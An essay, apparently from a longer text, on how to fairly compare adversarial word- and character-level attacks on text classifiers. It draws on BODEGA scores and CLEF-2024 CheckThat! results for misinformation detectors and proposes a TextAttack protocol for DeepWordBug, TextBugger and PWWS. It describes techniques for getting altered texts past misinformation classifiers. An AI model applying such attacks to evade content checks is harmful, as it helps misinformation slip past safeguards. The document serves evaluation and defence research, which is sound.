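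*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to evaluate a beam search that deletes words or replaces them with words from a language model. The search usually continues until it has ten successful texts, then returns the one closest to the original by BLEURT score. The table gives results for an LSTM classifier on Covid-19 tweets. OpenFact, a rival entry from a 2024 competition, combines several existing attacks.

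| Attack | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Semantic | Character | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 0.72 | 99% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 837 |
| OpenFact | 0.72 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.96 | Not published |
| BERT-Attack | 0.50 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.95 | 127 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.33 | 48% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 61 |

BeamAttack and OpenFact have the same score, but BeamAttack changed more decisions and OpenFact stayed closer to the original texts. Which is better depends on whether the attacker cares more about getting every message through or keeping its wording.

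The score does not account for the number of queries, and BODEGA does not limit it. BeamAttack used about 14 times as many queries as DeepWordBug here. On Twitter rumour threads with BERT as the victim, it used 10,619 queries per text, compared with 233 for DeepWordBug.

The attacks were also not tuned equally. Fazla and colleagues tuned BeamAttack separately for each task and victim, on samples of 10 to 50 texts, while BODEGA runs DeepWordBug with OpenAttack's default settings. The default limit of five words is tight for a long news article.

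A more serious problem is that BeamAttack selects its final text with BLEURT, the same model that BODEGA uses to judge meaning. The search chooses among ten candidates and may pick one that BLEURT overrates. In one example, the attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "stopped being pants".

In the competition, human judgments differed greatly from the automatic score. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams, including OpenFact and BeamAttack's creators, attacked three victim models on five tasks. Two people judged each of 100 successful examples per team from the fact-checking task, and a third settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

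The success rates in the table are for fact checking with RoBERTa as the victim model. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of examples that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main edits | Average BODEGA score | Success rate | Kept the meaning | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Word replacements | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Word replacements and deletions | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
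| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word replacements | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, word replacements | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores have the lowest valid success rates. SINAI ranks first on human ratings alone, although its attack failed on half of the texts. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz have the highest valid success rates, but their order is uncertain because TurQUaz's 62% has a margin of error of about 9.5 points.

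Fact checking is an unusually strict test of meaning because changing a single date can make a true claim false, so the word-replacement attacks might keep the correct label more often on film reviews. The leading attacks all used look-alike characters or split words, so a filter for unusual characters could change the ranking again.

The valid success rate is easier to interpret than the BODEGA score because it estimates the share of texts on which the attack really worked. It is a better headline figure, provided the report also gives the rate's two parts and the number of queries.

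### Matching the experiment to the question

"Which attack is best?" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Question | Keep the same | Let vary | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which search method is best? | Transformation, constraints, victim and texts | Search method | Success against queries |
| Which kind of edit is most damaging? | Search method, query limit, test of validity, victim and texts | Transformation | Valid success rate |
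| Which whole attack is best for a given purpose? | Threat model, victim and texts | Transformation and search method | Success against queries and against size of change |

To compare typos with synonyms, for example, a researcher could run both through the same greedy search, with the same word ranking and number of candidates per word. People should judge whether the edits are valid, because an automatic distance measure may favour one kind of edit. The result would show which edits do more damage under that search, but not whether DeepWordBug is better than PWWS, since the two attacks also rank words differently.

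### A protocol for DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS

A comparison of these three as whole attacks could use the following settings in TextAttack. The exact numbers are suggestions.

1. State the threat model. The attacker sees confidence scores, accepts any wrong label and needs readers to recognise the text's original topic. The text does not have to look unedited.
2. Use TextAttack's BERT classifier for AG's News as the victim, which makes the results easier to relate to older ones. Then repeat the experiment on a current language model trained for the same task.
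3. Draw 1,000 random test items that the victim classifies correctly both with and without the character filter described in step 6. Set aside another 100 for choosing any settings.
4. Give all three attacks the same constraints. They may change at most 30% of the words, may not change a word twice, and must leave the same list of stopwords alone. Count a split word as one changed word. Remove DeepWordBug's edit limit and TextBugger's similarity threshold, since neither suits all three attacks.
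5. Allow each attack to submit 500 different texts to the victim per item, including those it uses to rank words. If an item has 25 editable words with ten synonyms each, PWWS needs 275 queries before its first edit, so a limit of 100 would rule it out.
6. Run every attack with the character filter off and then on. The filter, which cleans up invisible characters and look-alikes, must be part of the victim during the search. Only TextBugger uses look-alikes, so a large change in the other two attacks' results would suggest a faulty filter.
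7. Use five seeds for DeepWordBug and TextBugger and one run for PWWS. With two filter settings, this makes 22 runs and at most 11 million queries. Comparing two DeepWordBug runs with each other provides a null test, like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A paired test should usually find no difference between them.
8. Record the number of queries and changed words at each attack's first success. All three attacks change one word at a time and stop when the label flips, so the same run supplies the curves for every smaller limit.
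9. For each attack and filter setting, draw 100 random successes that changed at most 20% of the words. Mix these 600 texts with 100 originals and show each text to three readers, who don't know which attack produced it. Readers first choose the topic, then say whether the text looks altered. No reader should see two versions of the same item.

The main result should be the valid success rate at a budget of 20% of words changed and 500 queries. The researchers choose this measure and budget before running the attacks. The table has space for the results at this budget.

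| Attack | Filter | Success rate | Correct topic, according to readers | Valid success rate | Looks altered | Median queries, failures included | Words changed on shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Off | | | | | | |
| DeepWordBug | On | | | | | | |
| TextBugger | Off | | | | | | |
| TextBugger | On | | | | | | |
| PWWS | Off | | | | | | |
| PWWS | On | | | | | | |

Along with the table, the report should include the two success curves for each filter setting and the readers' accuracy on the originals. One attack ranks above another only if the confidence interval for the difference in their valid success rates excludes zero; otherwise, they tie. Comparing three attacks means testing three pairs, which raises the chance of a false finding. Using 98.3% intervals instead of 95% ones would offset this.

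The human check will probably limit the precision of the ranking. If readers give the correct topic for 80% of an attack's 100 examples, that share alone has a margin of error of about 8 points. Attacks that differ by a few points will therefore tie unless readers judge many more texts.

### Reporting checklist

- The threat model, including who or what checks the text
- The toolkit's release number, each attack's full configuration and every departure from the standard recipe
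- The victim's exact name, its input processing and filters, and its accuracy on unchanged text
- The list of attacked texts and how the researchers chose them
- The limits on changes, and whether the attack applied them during the search or the researchers applied them afterwards
- The query limit, what counts as a query, and any queries used for tuning
- The number of seeds, the success curves, and how many texts each attack beat that the other did not, for every pair
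- The questions that readers answered, the number of readers and texts, and how often the readers agreed
- The adversarial examples themselves, so that other researchers can measure them in other ways
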